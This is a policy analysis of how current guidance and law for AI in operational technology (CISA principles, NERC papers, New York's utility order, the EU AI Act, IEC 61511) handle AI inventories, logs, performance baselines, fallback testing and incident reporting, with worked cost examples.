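Companies have little reason to pool their counts of rejected commands and sensor faults unless they are required to. Current rules and guidance for AI in physical systems mostly call for inventories, logs and performance figures. They often call for a fallback but seldom for testing it, and they include almost nothing that would oblige an operator to find out how the plant would run without the AI.

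### Which rules apply to whom

Nine government agencies, led by the American cybersecurity agency CISA and Australia's cyber security centre, published the most detailed advice, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, in December 2025. Operational technology is the hardware and software that monitors and controls physical equipment. The guidance is voluntary and focuses on machine learning, large language models and AI agents, though operators may also apply it to older kinds of automation.

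NERC sets mandatory reliability standards for the North American grid, but its white paper *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Real-Time System Operations* (November 2024) is advisory. It treats AI mainly as an aid to control-room staff, who remain responsible for decisions. This approach suits a demand forecast better than Swissgrid's automatic balancing software. NERC's latest proposals concern data centres as large customers, so they would not cover an AI tool in a control room. Patel (2026) reports in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC and PJM each submitted a proposal on such computational loads to the federal regulator in November 2026.

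New York's Public Service Commission issued an order covering electric, gas and water utilities on 17 September 2026. According to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, utilities had 60 days to file a complete inventory of their AI uses and disclose their AI policies, which the commission will compare with accepted governance frameworks. The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) adds that utilities must report twice a year and state whether they use classical machine learning or generative AI.

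The European Union's AI Act, the broadest binding law, classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in the operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component either performs a safety function or endangers people or property if it fails. The preamble narrows this to systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function, such as water-pressure monitoring.

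An optimiser that only trims a data centre's cooling bill is therefore probably outside the high-risk class. Grid-balancing software is harder to classify. Its failure could endanger people, which fits the definition, but the preamble describes safety components as ones the system can function without, and a grid cannot function without balancing. Chemical plants are not on the list, but AI used in them can still be high-risk if it is a safety component of machinery or pressure equipment that needs independent assessment.

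The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for high-risk systems in critical infrastructure and 2 August 2027 for those in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Operators need to check the Act's current consolidated text to see which dates apply to them. Under the original text, most systems already in service on the start date are exempt until their design changes significantly, so many existing controllers could remain exempt for years.

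Functional-safety standards cover equipment that has to act correctly to prevent harm. IEC 61511, the main one for process plants, applies to safety functions such as an automatic shut-off, whether or not the plant uses AI. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) discusses AI in safety functions but sets no requirements.

The table compares these instruments on the three ways in which a contribution can stay hidden.

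| Instrument | Comparison with running without the AI | Signs that other controllers are compensating | Tests of fallbacks and rarely used functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA guidance (voluntary) | Performance indicators, but no baseline method | Logs of the AI and of components that rely on it | Plans for reverting, but no test schedule |
| NERC white paper (voluntary) | No requirement | No requirement | No requirement |
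| New York order, as reported | Inventory only | Inventory only | Inventory and policies only |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Accuracy metrics and performance data | Event logs from the AI system | Backup plans, but no periodic test |
| IEC 61511, safety functions | No requirement | Records of how often the safety function has to act | Periodic proof tests |

### Inventories and logs

CISA recommends that operators list their AI components and any other components that rely on them. The second list is more useful and harder to compile. In the chiller plant, the building management system relies on the learned controller's setpoints. A software inventory would omit two other dependents: a 400 kW replacement chiller that is big enough only because the AI lowers the afternoon peak, and the tenant who leased the spare cooling.

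New York's regulators are worried about dependence on AI and list "functional brittleness" among the risks. An inventory reveals dependence only if each entry states what would happen without the tool. Reports six months apart could also show when a utility moved a tool from giving advice to direct control, if the commission asks for that information.

CISA advises operators to log the time, inputs and outputs of an AI system, and to give the AI an identity in the logs that nobody can confuse with a person or another machine. One expert told Wilden in October 2026 that most utilities could not reconstruct an AI system's actions. That was an opinion rather than a survey result, but if it is even roughly right, many utilities don't yet have such logs. Wilden also reports that outputs nobody can audit are holding back wider use of AI.

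The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and the organisations that use them must keep the logs for at least six months. Six months is too short for equipment that depends on the weather, because comparing this July with last July requires at least a year of records. A year of records needs little storage. Logging 50 measurements and 12 settings every five minutes produces about 6.5 million numbers a year, or roughly 50 megabytes.

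Logs can also miss a change in the model itself. NERC's standard CIP-010 requires utilities to keep a baseline record of the software, network ports and security patches on important systems, and to control changes to it. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* points out that a vendor can change how a tool behaves by updating its model, without altering anything in that baseline. Ampyx Cyber, a consultancy, sells compliance services, but the gap is easy to see when the model runs on the vendor's servers.

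An operator can close much of this gap without the vendor's help by storing a few hundred past situations and running them through the model every week. If the model used to output 22°C for a particular hot afternoon and now outputs 24°C, it has changed, even if its version number is the same. This works only if the vendor lets the operator submit test inputs. If the model's owner refits it every day, small changes are normal, so the operator would look for unusually large ones.

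### Accuracy without a baseline

CISA warns that models can lose accuracy when input data differs from their training data or when the production process changes. It recommends using performance indicators to track the AI's effectiveness over time and holding regular reviews with vendors and operators. It does not explain how to separate the AI's effect from the effects of other changes.

Its own example has this problem. A fictional company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, and counts the project a success if downtime falls by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. Suppose downtime drops from 200 hours a year to 150, which meets the first target. If an overhaul in the same year would have cut it to 160 hours anyway, the AI prevented only 10 of those 160 hours, or about 6%. The company would report success whether the AI or the overhaul caused most of the drop, and it would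 have no reason to investigate if the AI later stopped preventing any downtime.

The guidance also describes using statistical process control to monitor a predictive maintenance system by finding outliers in the downtime it predicts. This check suits a tool that only reads data, but it would be less useful for a learned controller whose setpoints get slightly worse each month, because none of them would be an outlier. CISA advises operators to keep updating models with new plant data. This improves accuracy but can hide fouling unless the operator also keeps an unchanged copy of an earlier model. CISA recommends maintaining a known good state to restore from a backup, and a saved model could serve as both that backup and the comparison for detecting fouling.

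Under the EU AI Act, the provider, usually the vendor, must supply instructions that state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The provider must also collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life. The deployer, the organisation operating the system, monitors it on the basis of those instructions, so its monitoring depends largely on what the vendor chose to include. If the instructions for a cooling controller specified only the error of its energy predictions, the operator could follow them for a decade while the saving fell from 13% to 3%.

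One clause comes close to addressing controllers that shape their own data. It requires developers of systems that keep learning in use to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The clause doesn't apply to frozen networks, although Lippi argues that they can also move a plant into unfamiliar conditions.

### Thresholds that compensation can defeat

CISA recommends setting thresholds at which a plant switches back to non-AI systems, for example when the AI's outputs fall below a performance or safety limit. How soon the plant switches back depends largely on which quantity the threshold applies to. A limit on chilled-water temperature would not trigger the switch until the chillers reached full capacity. A threshold on control effort, or on the share of AI commands that the building management system alters, would trigger it sooner. For example, an operator might switch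 back if that share exceeded 20% for a week.

A plant that follows CISA's advice closely should have the data for the second threshold. The agencies want operators to log the inputs and outputs of AI components and of the components that rely on them. The building management system relies on an AI component, so the logs would hold each command before and after the safety check. The EU AI Act is weaker here because it requires providers to analyse a system's interaction with other AI systems where relevant, and an ordinary PID controller is not an AI system.

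CISA also urges caution about giving AI direct control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. It recommends limiting such control without a human in the loop and adding points where a person must intervene. These measures would help with a sudden, visible error but probably not with a run of slightly expensive choices, as with Swissgrid's tool. CISA's advice to validate AI outputs with other sensors is more promising for hidden faults, because a second measurement, like the flow signal Buncefield lacked, doesn't depend on anyone's attention.

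### Fallbacks and rarely used functions

The guidance is stronger on fallbacks. CISA recommends mechanisms that return a process to conventional automation or manual control, and wants operators to include plans for bypassing or replacing a failed AI system in their existing safety and emergency procedures. Contracts should let the operator decide when to disable AI features, which matters most to small utilities that buy AI inside other products. The agencies also warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails.

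But the guidance sets no interval for testing the fallback or practising manual control. Without such tests, an operator with a bypass plan written in 2026 can't know whether the old rules will still be able to cool the building in 2030. The EU AI Act has a similar gap. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as a way to make a system robust, and it requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to stop it, but it doesn't require them to test periodically what happens when they do.

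Regulators have required such tests of conventional equipment for years. NERC's standard PRC-005 requires owners to test protective relays, which disconnect faulty equipment, at least every six years. The limit is 12 years for digital relays that monitor themselves and raise an alarm if they fail. This is a useful model for AI because owners with better monitoring can test less often. Another NERC standard, TOP-010, requires transmission operators to have a monitor that notifies them if their alarm processor fails, a warning that FirstEnergy's control room lacked in 2003.

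IEC 61511 requires operators of process plants to proof-test safety functions periodically and to compare how often each function has to act with the rate the designers assumed. This comparison can reveal a failing learned controller that isn't part of the safety system. For example, if the designers assumed that a high-level shut-off would have to act once in ten years, and demands arrive at random at that rate, the chance of two or more in one year is about 0.5%. Two in one year would be good evidence that something upstream has got worse, although the cause might be a valve rather than the controller.

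The standard also limits how far designers may trust the ordinary control system. Unless that system itself meets the standard, they must assume that it will cause dangerous failures at least 10⁻⁵ times an hour, or about once in 11 years. This limit applies even to a learned controller with a spotless record. The plant's safety then depends on the separate protection, which staff can test without knowing what the AI contributes.

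Standards bodies have been reluctant to allow AI in protection systems. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the general standard on which IEC 61511 builds, recommends against using AI to correct faults at all but the lowest of its four safety levels. ISO/IEC TR 5469, which the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series is intended to succeed, is more open to AI. It discusses supervision functions that keep an AI system within safe limits, mechanisms for switching away from it, and feedback from incidents in operation. CISA notes that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that critical infrastructure demands, and that most international AI standards are designed for office IT.

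Plant operators could borrow a method from UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products such as driverless vehicles. Developers write down the assumptions behind their safety argument and choose indicators that would show in operation if an assumption had become false. In the chiller plant, one assumption is that the old rules can keep the water below 9°C if they take over at 8°C. The indicator would be the highest water temperature reached in each real or practice handover, corrected for the weather. A rise from 8.6°C to 8.9°C over three years would warn the operator before the water reached 9°C.

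### What counts as a reportable incident

Most reporting duties do not apply when a component declines without triggering an alarm. Under the EU AI Act, a serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Providers must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, within 10 days if someone has died, or within two days if it involves such a disruption of infrastructure. A deployer that finds a serious incident must immediately inform the provider and the authorities.

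The word "irreversible" makes this standard hard to meet. Read literally, it might exclude even the April 2025 blackout in Spain, because power returned everywhere in the country within 16 hours. Deaths or serious damage could still make such an event reportable on other grounds. A damping function that stopped working in calm conditions would not qualify.

The Act requires action earlier in one case. A deployer with reason to believe that a system presents a risk to health or safety must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. But an operator who never tests the damping function won't have evidence of such a risk. The duty could even discourage testing, since a failed test would oblige the operator to suspend the system and report it. Because so few incidents are on record, regulators would learn more from routine test results, including passes, than from incident reports.

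### The case against stricter rules, and the reply

The objection on cost is fair for components that only save energy. Suppose a chiller plant would use 4,000 MWh a year under its old rules, at €100 per MWh, and the AI saves 13%, or €52,000. A switchback test that turns the AI off on a random 10% of days gives up about €5,200 of that a year. If the saving fell to 3%, the owner would lose €40,000 a year. With daily noise of 10%, the test would take about three months to detect the fall, so it would save about €30,000 in the first year. On these figures, the test pays for itself within a year only if the chance of such a fall is above roughly one in six, though a lower chance is enough if the decline would otherwise last several years.

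Some owners will reasonably decide against measurement. The money at stake is theirs, so a regulator has little reason to overrule them unless customers or a public subsidy pay for the promised saving. A rule that requires measurement is easiest to justify when others depend on the function. For example, a generator that provides too little voltage support saves its owner trouble but puts the rest of the grid at risk, which is why Spain's lack of a penalty mattered.

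A rule that requires operators to switch off a stabilising function can cause the accident it was meant to prevent, so regulators should not require random switchbacks for a damping controller. They could instead require the kind of bounded test that operators already run on power system stabilisers. Other fallbacks can be tested during a planned shutdown or on a mild day, as long as someone calculates what the result implies for a hot day.

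Plant managers who consider a handover too dangerous to try on a quiet morning with experienced staff present should not count on it in an emergency. The exceptions are functions that a test would use up or damage. For these, operators have to rely on inspecting the parts and testing samples.

Compulsory tests can also become mere paperwork. At Texas City, a supervisor stopped the alarm checks and then signed them off. A regulator could make this harder by requiring data instead of a signature, including the recorded water temperatures from the last handover, the outdoor temperature that day, and the model version that was running. A company could still choose a cool day for the test, but the regulator would see this from the outdoor temperature.
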